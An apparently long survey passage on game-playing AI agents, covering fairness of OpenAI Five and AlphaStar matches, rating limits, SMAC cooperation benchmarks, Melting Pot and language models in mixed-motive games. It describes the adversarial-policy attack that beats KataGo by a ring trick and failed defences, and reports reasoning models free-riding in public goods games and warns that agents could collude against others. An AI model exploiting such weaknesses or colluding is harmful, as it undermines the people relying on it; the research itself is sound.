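OpenAI gave its agents data instead of pictures because it wanted to study planning, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. The agents got all the data at once, which people cannot do, but Berner and colleagues doubt that this distorted the comparison much. However, people could see a few small details that the data left out.

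The agents' average reaction time of 217 ms comes from how OpenAI connected the network to the game. The agents looked at every fourth frame, and the game ran for four more frames while the network chose an action. They therefore took five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 ms, to respond to an unexpected event. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 ms to react to something they see, and they probably take longer in the middle of a Dota 2 game. The agents' average also stayed the same however much was going on, whereas a person may be looking at another part of the map.

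In capture the flag, the agents saw a less detailed picture than people did but reacted faster. By one measure, they took 258 ms to respond when an opponent came into sight, compared with 559 ms for people. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. People did better at long range, probably because they saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 17% of people's tags were at distances of more than five map units, compared with 0.5% of the agents'.

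To test how much aim mattered, the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level. The agents won less often, but still more often than people did. They weren't retrained, so they were using a style learned with much better aim, and agents trained with the lower accuracy might have done better. Agents slowed to human reaction times had also captured more flags than people. Together, these results are good evidence that the agents did not win on reflexes alone.

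### The dispute over AlphaStar's first matches

DeepMind first presented AlphaStar in January 2019, showing ten games it had played the month before against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won all ten, but the conditions favoured it. It could see details anywhere on the visible map without moving a camera, and the limits on its speed were looser than those set later. Both series used only one map and one race, and TLO plays a different race professionally.

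Critics objected to AlphaStar's speed and its view of the whole map. StarCraft players control dozens of units, so a player who can give precise orders in several places at once can win battles with an army that would otherwise lose. A person also has to choose where to look, and watching one fight leaves less attention for another. MaNa then won a live game against an early version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera. The result was consistent with the critics' argument, but one game against a prototype isn't enough to tell how much AlphaStar's earlier success had depended on seeing the whole map.

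By October, DeepMind had trained AlphaStar to play all three races and had given it a camera and a stricter limit of 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. That limit isn't comparable with the game's own count of actions, because the game can count one of AlphaStar's actions as up to three and leaves out camera movements, which DeepMind included. By the game's count, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, and people averaged between 234 and 317. AlphaStar's peak rates were also lower than people's.

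Even with the same number of actions, an agent can have more control than a person, because people often repeat a command or click out of habit, while a program can make every action different and exact. The limit also lets an agent use most of its 22 actions in a short fight and then wait.

AlphaStar decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 ms later. It would therefore take at least 185 ms on average to see an event that happened at a random moment, and a further delay of 110 ms brings its average reaction time to about 300 ms or more.

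Some differences in information and control remained after October. Vinyals and colleagues list several:

- AlphaStar could select any group of its units, wherever they were, more freely than people can.
- It could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person, though places inside it less accurately.
- It received facts that people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy and the time until that enemy could attack again.

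TLO judged the new conditions "very fair", and said the agent's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, because it had learned from human games. TLO's opinion is well informed, but he had advised the project and was an author of its paper. MaNa also welcomed the limits, and added in DeepMind's announcement that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for a real-time match between a person and a computer.

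Vinyals and colleagues also tested the camera and speed limits separately. Agents trained only by imitation won less often against the built-in Elite player when they had to use the camera. To test the speed limit, the researchers trained new agents with different allowances and compared their ratings. Much lower allowances made the agents considerably weaker, but higher ones did not make them stronger. The researchers suggest that faster agents may have spent their training on perfecting the control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

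This test shows that extra speed did not help an agent in early training, but it does not show that speed would give no advantage in a match with a person. The test used the short training runs described earlier, and a fast agent with longer to train might have learned both control and strategy. The agents also played other programs, which do not lose track of a battle in the way people do.

### Restrictions and hero selection in Dota 2

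Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five, unlike AlphaStar, played a simplified game without a camera. OpenAI had removed four items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve and directed the courier, the unit that delivers items to heroes. Berner and colleagues believe the network could have learned to do these tasks better, so the scripts probably held the agents back. The team had no need to replace the scripts once the agents were beating professionals.

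The restriction to 17 heroes probably helped the agents, which had trained only on the restricted game. Professionals know how more than a hundred heroes combine, but most of that knowledge was useless in these matches. The small pool also let OpenAI's program compare all 4.9 million possible pairs of teams during hero selection. With 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs.

In the first game against OG, the program estimated the agents' chance of winning at 52.8% before OG picked its first hero and 65.1% after. It estimated that OG's next two picks lowered OG's chances further, and that its last two were the best available. These estimates come from games between copies of the agents, so they don't measure how well OG could play those heroes. One of them was Riki, which people play very differently from the agents. Still, OG seems to have started the game at a disadvantage unrelated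 to reflexes or teamwork.

OpenAI lifted some restrictions over time, and the agents' results against strong teams improved:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by the agents | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, extra couriers, no invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators' team | 2–1 | Extra couriers; the audience picked heroes for the lost game |
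| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Extra couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | Line-ups set in advance |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Line-ups set in advance for two games |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Varied, including two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | One game with the usual selection reversed |
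| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | None beyond the restricted game |

All five of the agents' losses lasted more than 35 minutes, while all seven of their wins up to August 2018 took less than 32. They later won two games of more than 48 minutes against Team Lithium. Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes and then won two, so it might have found a weakness in the agents. From October 2018 on, no team in the table won a game against the agents, though none played more than four.

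### Giving people time to find weaknesses

OpenAI let the public play against its agents from 18 to 21 April 2019, partly to see whether anyone could find a way to beat them consistently. In this "Arena", 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. The agents won 7,215 games, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42.

OpenAI's count of wins included 3,140 games that people abandoned. Some left right after the heroes were chosen, and a few probably had technical problems. Without these games, the agents still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The true figure could be somewhat lower if people often gave up games they might have won, but Berner and colleagues report that players usually left when they were losing.

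The repeat wins are more informative than the overall win rate. Since 29 teams won 42 games, 13 of those wins went to teams that had already won once. If every team had played equally often and had the same small chance of winning, even one repeat win would have been unlikely. The winning teams were therefore much stronger than the rest, had found something that worked, or had played many more games. Telling these explanations apart would require each team's results in order. For example, a team that lost ten games and then won five in a row may have found a reliable way to beat the agents.

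People had more time in a smaller capture the flag experiment, in which two professional games testers played against the same pair of agents for twelve hours and could talk to each other throughout. By the end, they were winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%, whereas no pair of people had beaten a pair of agents in the main tournament. Practice may not account for the whole difference, because the testers had several advantages over the tournament players, including a fixed map. The agents also could not learn from their defeats. But the agents still won more than two-thirds of the games, so the testers had found a plan that worked only sometimes.

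AlphaStar's published evaluation included no such test. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, which matched it with people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of games when players worked out which account was AlphaStar's, and used several accounts in the final round to make this harder. Anonymity is sensible for estimating ordinary playing strength because it keeps opponents from preparing specially, but it also means that hardly anyone could use what they had learned from one game in the next. Vinyals and colleagues say that their matches do not measure how easily someone who played AlphaStar repeatedly could exploit it.

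### What a rating hides

AlphaStar's final ratings rest on 30 games for each race. For ratings *r* and *s*, the model behind them gives approximately

P(the player rated *r* wins) = Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over 30 even games, luck alone typically shifts the share of wins by about 9 percentage points. By this formula, that corresponds to about 130 rating points. The lead of AlphaStar's Protoss agent over its Terran agent, 227 points, could therefore easily be luck.

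The ratings show that AlphaStar was very strong. About 90,000 players were ranked in the European leagues, and AlphaStar was above 99.8% of them, so at most about 180 were ahead of it. Its best rating was 6,275, slightly below the 6,336 of TLO, a professional player. In October, AlphaStar was therefore comparable to a working professional, but the result does not show that it could beat the best players in the world.

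A rating also depends on the opponents used to calculate it. OpenAI rated its agents against 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Older versions had trained on older editions of Dota 2 but were tested on the newest one, which made the later agents' progress look larger than it was. Since the reference agents mostly came from one training run, they may also have shared weaknesses that none of them had learned to exploit.

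Even with perfect data, one number cannot describe an agent that beats most opponents but always loses to a particular strategy. Suppose an agent plays 20 opponents with equal ratings, beats 19 of them every time and always loses to the last. Its 95% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 510 points, so the Elo formula gives the last opponent a 5% chance of winning, when it actually wins every time. Someone choosing an agent for ordinary matches might accept this, but anyone whose opponents can choose their strategy should care more about the agent's worst result than its average.

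The clearest demonstration comes from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any person. KataGo did not change while the attacker learned. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, reports that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not recognise the danger until too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat leading Go programs without a computer's help.

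Such a policy is called adversarial because it is trained to exploit one opponent's mistakes instead of to play well in general. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained for the same purpose, but DeepMind used them to fix the main agents' weaknesses during training. Such weaknesses were difficult to fix in Go. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. A program can therefore be superhuman on average and still have a weakness its developers know about but cannot fully remove.

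Unlike the Arena teams and Battle.net players, these attackers could play as many training games as they needed against a frozen program. Their success doesn't prove that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar had a flaw as serious as KataGo's. But ordinary games would probably not have revealed one, since KataGo had become superhuman and kept its reputation despite its flaw.

### Grok 5 and League of Legends

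Plans for a new match have revived some of the old disputes about fairness. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a commercial game similar to Dota 2 for two teams of five. According to Financial News, Musk said Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, whereas OpenAI Five had trained only on Dota 2.

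GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes Musk's two conditions for the match. Grok may see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with vision no better than 20/20, and its reaction latency and click rate must be "no faster than human". T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. A co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes the game, offered to discuss the match. Most commentators quoted by Sheep Esports expected T1 to win, and Outlook Respawn reported that T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, agreed at a press conference.

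The camera rule is stricter than anything OpenAI Five or AlphaStar had to follow, because the model would have to recognise everything from an image. The speed rule is less clear, because professionals react faster than most people and a limit on the average click rate would still permit bursts. Neither rule covers click accuracy, although aim was one of the agents' main advantages in capture the flag. The conditions also leave open how many games T1 could play to look for the model's weaknesses, and whether one model would control all five characters, which would make coordinating the team much easier.

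When Musk made the proposal, Sheep Esports noted that the date and detailed conditions were still unknown. Nearly a year later, in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), he still spoke of Grok 5 as a future model. By early December 2026, there was no report that the match had taken place.

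## Did these systems show cooperation between separate agents?

Teammates in these games usually shared one network and one reward, so their teamwork might be a single policy controlling several players. Copies of a network can still count as separate agents if each must decide from its own view of the game. However, later tests showed that agents can win many cooperative games without paying much attention to one another. The five games also leave out conflicts of interest between partners. DeepMind built another environment, Melting Pot, to study those conflicts.

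### One policy in several places

AlphaStar moves hundreds of units, but its army is not usually described as a group of cooperating agents, because one network receives everything the player can see and gives all the orders. OpenAI Five is close to this. Its five copies of one network received almost the same information, so it is not surprising that they agreed.

One argument for treating the copies as separate agents is that they don't make quite the same calculation. In OpenAI Five, as Berner and colleagues describe it, each hero's copy has its own memory, and the marker for its hero leads it to different actions. The argument is stronger for hide-and-seek, where a hider behind a wall can't see what its teammate sees and has to act on what the teammate will probably do. It is stronger still for Hanabi, where players can see each other's cards but not their own.

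Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents also reached all six stages with separate networks, so sharing a network was not essential. But separate networks that train together for millions of games can come to depend on each other's behavior as much as copies of one network do, so the number of networks doesn't establish whether separate agents were cooperating.

The standard formal model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), distinguishes agents by the information they have. All agents receive the same reward, but each must choose its actions from its own history of observations and actions. Finding the best set of policies is extremely hard in the worst case, because each agent has to allow for everything its teammates might have seen and how they would respond. A particular game may be much easier, so researchers have to check whether its agents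 need to reason this way.

### Tests that could tell the difference

One test of cooperation is to replace a teammate with an equally skilled one from another training run. The score should stay about the same if agents respond to what their partner does, and fall if they rely on habits formed together. Cross-play in Hanabi is such a test, and many self-play agents failed it badly. The original pairs may still have been coordinating, but their coordination depended on a familiar partner.

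Another test is to remove information that teammates share. For example, OpenAI could have cut the narrow link between its five copies, or delayed each hero's information about the others. A third test is to train a team whose members can't observe one another, and count as cooperation only what the ordinary team achieves beyond that. This comparison can miss some coordination, because agents that can't see one another can still learn to follow a timetable.

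In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas in a small game. At every step, four agents with separate networks each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and they share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. The researchers also trained "blind" agents that observed nothing. They then replaced two of the four agents in each team with scripted ones that cycled through the possible actions.

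| Agents | Score with the original team | Score with two teammates replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did well because all four settled into fixed patterns, which they could predict without looking. The sighted agents had mostly learned to rely on the same patterns, since their actions depended very little on what they observed. After the swap, they did no better than the blind ones. Training separate networks had therefore not taught the agents to respond to one another.

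The earlier agents had ignored their observations because they did not need them to play the game, but the same kind of network could learn to use observations of its partners when it had to. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two scripted partners that started each game at a random point in their cycle. Agents with memory learned to work out the cycle from what they saw, and blind agents failed.

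### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues tried to build a standard test of cooperation between agents with separate views. The test, called SMAC, uses only the battles from StarCraft II. Each unit in one army has its own agent, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy army. An agent sees what is within nine units of distance and can shoot at enemies within six. It can't send messages or tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

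The 14 scenarios have between two and 27 units on the agents' side. The team shares a reward for the damage it does, with bonuses for killing enemies and winning. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, but don't waste shots on an enemy that is about to die. In a scenario called "corridor", six units have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them. A simple script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy won 90% of games in one scenario but none in nine others, including corridor.

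As in OpenAI Five, all agents in these first experiments ran copies of one network, with a marker to tell them apart. Samvelyan and colleagues call the agents independent because each acts only on its own observations. The learning method may still use the full state of the battle during training.

The best method they tested, QMIX, relies on this extra information. Each agent *i* uses its own history to estimate a value Qᵢ for each possible action. During training, another network that sees the full state combines these values into an estimate for the team, Q_team, subject to the condition

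∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*.

In QMIX, a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. So if each agent picks its highest-valued action, the team gets the combination of actions with the highest estimated value, and the agents can play without the extra network. In a battle between two equal armies of eight, QMIX won 97% of games, while an older method in which each agent learned independently won 10%. In the corridor scenario, QMIX won only 1% of its games.

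### Independent learners do well

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. In theory this is a poor way to learn, because the teammates' behaviour keeps changing and an agent can't always tell bad luck from a teammate's experiment. But Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that it worked well in SMAC. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind OpenAI Five, with a critic that received only the agent's own observations. A year later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared independent PPO with PPO that used a centralised critic, and with a carefully tuned QMIX. The median win rates in three of the hardest scenarios were:

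| Scenario | QMIX, 2019 | Independent PPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | PPO with centralised critic, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 against 24) | 1% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| 6 against 8 | 3% | 60% | 84% | 88% | 9% |
| 8 against 9 | 2% | 90% | 83% | 84% | 83% |

QMIX's improvement shows how much these numbers depend on tuning and training, so the comparison of critics needs the same caution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared their 2020 results with another group's figures of 0%, 9% and 80% for a centralised critic, which made it look as if seeing the whole battle had made learning worse. The difference almost disappeared in the 2021 experiments, where the critic received the agent's own observations as well as the full state. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), independent PPO again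 equalled or slightly beat the centralised version in several scenarios, such as 78% against 75% for five units facing six.

These results show that agents can learn to win these battles without a critic that sees the whole battlefield. They don't show that the agents fought without coordinating, because "independent" describes how the agents learn, and independent learners can still learn to time their attacks together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' agents also shared both the policy and the critic rather than using separate networks.

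They also suggest that SMAC lacks one of the harder problems of cooperation. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both attack, lose 2 if only one does, and get nothing if both wait. Early in training, each attacks one time in ten. Attacking is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, while waiting is worth −0.2, because the partner sometimes attacks alone. Both agents learn to wait, although attacking together would be best. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO fails this way in a simple hunting game, but apparently not in SMAC. They suggest that agents can join a battle one after another instead of having to commit all at once.

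In Hanabi, where players hold hidden cards, a centralised critic helped with five players but not with two. In the 2021 comparison, independent PPO averaged 24.00 with two players and PPO with a centralised critic averaged 23.89. With five players, they averaged 20.75 and 23.04. A critic with a full view seems to help more when agents have more to work out about what the others know.

### Winning battles without watching them

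In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem with SMAC. They trained agents whose policies received only the time step and the agent's own number. Such a policy is called open-loop because it gets no feedback from the game. Each agent in effect follows a timetable, such as moving left for ten steps and then attacking enemy number three.

In four scenarios, the open-loop agents did as well as agents that could see. One was the battle between equal armies of eight, where agents trained with PPO won 97% of games in the 2021 experiments. In several other scenarios, the open-loop agents were clearly worse but still won many games. Ellis and colleagues found only four scenarios in which no open-loop policy did well, including the three in the table above.

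A timetable works because the units in each scenario always start in the same places and the scripted enemy behaves much the same way every time. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this by hiding every feature of the battle and testing how well they could still predict QMIX's estimates of future reward. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5–10% of the average estimate.

The open-loop agents still had some information about nearby enemies. SMAC gives each agent a list of available actions, and attacking an enemy is available only when that enemy is within range. Ellis and colleagues left this filter in place, so an agent could give high priority to attacking and rely on the filter to block the attack until an enemy was in range. Some of the wins may be due as much to this filter as to the agents' learned timing.

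Agents that follow a good timetable are coordinated in one sense, and may even concentrate their fire perfectly, but none of them is responding to a teammate. A single controller could have planned all their actions in advance. A high win rate in such a scenario is therefore no evidence that agents with separate views can work together when something unexpected happens.

### How SMACv2 tries to require cooperation

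SMACv2 draws each team's units at random from three types and varies where the armies start. In some battles they face each other in mirror-image positions, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents. Different types of unit have different sight and attack ranges, as in the real game. An agent can't rely on a timetable when it doesn't know what kind of unit it will control or where it will start.

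The open-loop policy failed in every new scenario. Ordinary agents won roughly half their games in many battles between equal numbers of units, but very few when 20 units faced 23. Independent PPO and PPO with a centralised critic again performed almost identically. When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions, PPO with a centralised critic won close to 100% of games, so the random starts account for much of the difficulty.

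Win rates still differ between methods in the new scenarios. According to *MAGIC* (2026), QMIX won 37% of battles between two teams of five Protoss units, and PPO with a centralised critic won 48%. A new method that encourages agents to influence one another won 67%. In five of the original SMAC scenarios, the same three methods averaged 70%, 78% and 90%.

Random starts force an agent to respond to what it sees, but it may still be able to ignore what its teammates know. Ellis and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, meaningful partial observability, which requires one agent to see something that matters to a teammate's decision and that the teammate can't see or infer. Most of SMAC doesn't meet this condition, because units start close together and see further than they can shoot.

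SMACv2 includes an extra challenge whose hardest version lets only the first agent to spot an enemy see that enemy, even if teammates later come within range. The teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues also removed the filter on available actions, because agents had been using it to find out which enemies were near. Six agents facing five enemies won nearly every game in some cases when all of them could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first to spot an enemy could see it. The difference directly measures how much the missing information matters, which a win rate alone can't do.

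### Measuring whether agents respond to one another

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for signs of such responses in 37 cooperative scenarios. Every agent had its own network. One of their measures asks how much agent *i*'s past helps to predict what agent *j* does next, after taking into account *j*'s own past. In simplified form, it is

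uncertainty about *j*'s action, given *j*'s past − uncertainty about it, given both pasts,

averaged over the game. Suppose agent *j* goes left or right with equal probability, but always follows *i*'s previous choice. Knowing *i*'s choice then removes all the uncertainty, and the measure is 1 bit. If *j* ignores *i*, it is zero. It is also zero if both agents follow a fixed timetable, however well the timetable fits together, so it detects responsiveness instead of mere agreement.

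Tessera and colleagues found some influence of this kind in 30 of the 37 scenarios. In SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC's battles, it appeared in six of nine original maps and two of three SMACv2-style maps. Three maps are too few to tell whether the similar proportions mean that the redesign did less than its creators hoped.

The count of 30 rests on a lenient test. The researchers compared each value with the average from games in which they had shuffled the actions, and a scenario passed if any agent exceeded that average under any of the training methods, which can happen by chance. The measure can also be positive if an enemy walks from *i*'s field of view into *j*'s, because *i*'s past then predicts what *j* is about to see. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures show statistical dependence, not causation. A swap or a blocked view would be better evidence, because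 it changes only what an agent knows.

Their comparison of agents with and without memory is firmer. Memory significantly improved the score in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 SMAX maps but none of the Overcooked kitchens, and not in Hanabi. Hanabi depends on remembering hints, but the software keeps the record of them for the agent. Tessera and colleagues also note that their training methods failed to make good use of memory in Hanabi, so memory might help there with a better method.

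### Partners with nothing to disagree about

Teammates in these games win and lose together, and opposing teams have nothing to bargain over. Even an agent that responds perfectly to its teammates has therefore encountered only one kind of cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma has a conflict between individual and shared interests that is missing here. Two players each choose whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both keep it than if they both break it.

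Sharing rewards removes the dilemma. Under OpenAI's "team spirit" formula with full sharing (a team spirit of 1), each player receives the average of the two scores. Keeping the agreement then earns 3 instead of 2.5 if the other player also keeps it, and 2.5 instead of 1 if the other breaks it. With these payoffs, keeping the agreement is the better choice in both cases whenever team spirit is above 0.8. Because the designers set the rewards this way, the agents don't have to learn to trust each other.

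Dafoe and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI research should pay more attention to mixed-motive games for this reason. Most relationships between people, companies and states involve some common interests and some conflict, and so will relationships between agents that act for different owners. They grouped the abilities such agents need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each becomes harder once interests diverge, because a message may be a lie, a promise needs something to make it credible, and a group needs norms or rules to deal with members who take advantage of the rest. They also warned that these abilities can do harm, since agents that cooperate well could collude against others or become better at making threats.

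Researchers have preferred shared rewards for practical reasons. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an agent's score in a mixed-motive game depends on which other agents take part, so results are hard to compare. They add that many useful systems have a single owner who can set one goal for all the agents, such as reducing traffic across a city. A common-payoff game is a reasonable model of such a system, but a poor model of traffic in which rival companies each want their own cars to go first.

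### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot, released by Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues in 2021, makes agents easier to compare by fixing which other agents they play with. It has many small games, most of them mixed-motive. In one called Clean Up, players earn reward by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns no reward, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others.

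Developers can train their agents in a game as they like. In the test, these agents play alongside a "background population" of ready-made agents that they have not encountered before. Some background agents contribute freely, and others contribute only if their partners do. In some tests the developer's agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, while in others they are the minority and have to adapt to how the larger group behaves. The first version had more than 80 such tests, and a later one had over 250.

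The score is the average reward of the developer's agents, so it measures how well they do among strangers, which isn't quite the same as how well they cooperate. Visitors who never clean the river can score highly if their hosts are generous, because the hosts' reward doesn't count. The tests in which the developer's agents are the majority partly correct for this, since a group of free riders soon runs out of apples.

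A 2023 contest based on Melting Pot attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues reported that several entries beat the established learning methods. After analysing the entries, they also identified ways the evaluation of cooperative ability needed to improve, so a winning score is not proof of general cooperative skill.

### Language models in mixed-motive games

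A follow-up contest in 2024 used Concordia, a simulator in which language-model agents act and talk in ordinary text. The scenarios ranged from negotiation to collective action, in which a group gains only if enough members take part. In 2025, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues reported that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably with unfamiliar partners, especially when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm.

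Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make language models more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Some ordinary models sustained high levels of cooperation, while models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 series, tended to contribute less and benefit from what others paid in. A model that works out its own best move will find that it ends up with more money by not paying, which is true in a single round.

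In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, another 2025 study, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at protecting its own interests than at coordinating with a partner. It did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. It did worse in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. A simple solution is to alternate between the two places, but GPT-4 failed to adapt to a partner who did so. Asking it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own improved its play.

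The models in these experiments are now well out of date, and their training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. The results are more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of current models. A team of hiders or Dota 2 heroes could not have revealed any of these failures, because none of the agents had private interests.

### Competition as a source of teamwork

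Defenders of the team games can reply that competition between teams is a good way to produce cooperation within them. A designer doesn't have to define teamwork or reward it directly, because a team that cooperates badly loses. Baker and colleagues note that a shared team reward was enough in hide-and-seek, without the population of agents or the learned internal rewards used in capture the flag.

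Competition can also create tasks that are too big for one agent. After the seekers learned to surf on boxes, the hiders had to lock every box before the seekers could move. The designers had not planned a task for three hiders, but teams of one or two often ran out of time, so a third hider became more valuable as the seekers improved.

SMAC's weakness strengthens this argument. Its agents could win by following a fixed schedule of actions, partly because the enemy was scripted and never learned. Against an opponent that learns, a fixed schedule would soon stop working, and agents would have more reason to watch the battle and each other. SMACv2 still uses a scripted enemy. Ellis and colleagues write that two teams of learning agents could in principle fight each other in it, but they left this to future work.

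Competition between teams therefore partly answers the doubt about separate agents, since it makes fixed routines less useful. It does less to address the lack of mixed motives. A common enemy gives teammates a reason to work together, but teammates in these games already shared a reward, so their interests didn't conflict. A better test would reward each agent partly for its own results and see whether the threat from the other team still kept teammates cooperating. OpenAI Five started roughly this way, with a team spirit of 0.3, at which a hero kept 76% of any reward it earned for itself. OpenAI then raised the value to 1, which removed the conflict between individual and team rewards before anyone had studied how the agents dealt with it.

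## Do skills learned in a game carry over to other tasks?

Agents that learn to cooperate in one game may not be useful in other tasks. Saying that a result "transfers" can mean that the trained agent does better at a new task, that the training method works on other problems, or that a finding about cooperation holds outside the game. Training methods have carried over best, mainly to other games and to language models. Trained agents have done better at some new tasks and worse at others. There is little evidence on whether findings about cooperation carry over, because most tests of transfer involve a single agent.

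### Five tests for the hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues tested agents trained in hide-and-seek on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same observations and actions. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with count-based exploration. In four of the tasks, the agents kept learning. In the fifth, a counting task, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the agent's memory.

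| Test | Task | Result of training in hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move left or right behind a wall, then tell how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, using ramps to get in and out of rooms without doors | Slightly better than both |
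| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since building shelters is what hiders do. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning tied to the situations where the agents learned them. For example, if a hider's network starts building only when a countdown is running and seekers are about to move, the skill may not appear in a task with no countdown or seekers. The researchers suspect that the three successes came from reusing the network's way of perceiving objects and rooms, which is easier than reusing a skill.

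A second experiment supports this explanation. Baker and colleagues repeated the tests with agents saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. On lock and return, agents improved with every stage, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the rest. First-stage agents were also by far the best at counting, an ability that later agents had lost. Training through the stages therefore improved memory and navigation more reliably than building. Most of these results come from only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

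Agents cope much better with changes inside their own game. Baker and colleagues tried games with four to six hiders instead of one to three, and with three or four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, even though having more hiders in itself makes the game harder, because all of them have to stay out of sight. Similarly, the capture-the-flag agents, which had trained on changing maps, beat people on maps that were new to both. A new map doesn't change the goal or the scoring, whereas in the shelter test, agents had to use a familiar skill for a different purpose.

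### Self-play and reasoning in language models

A language model already has general knowledge and can write out its reasoning, so games might improve skills that it also uses elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play, with one model playing both sides, on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. It then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

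| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

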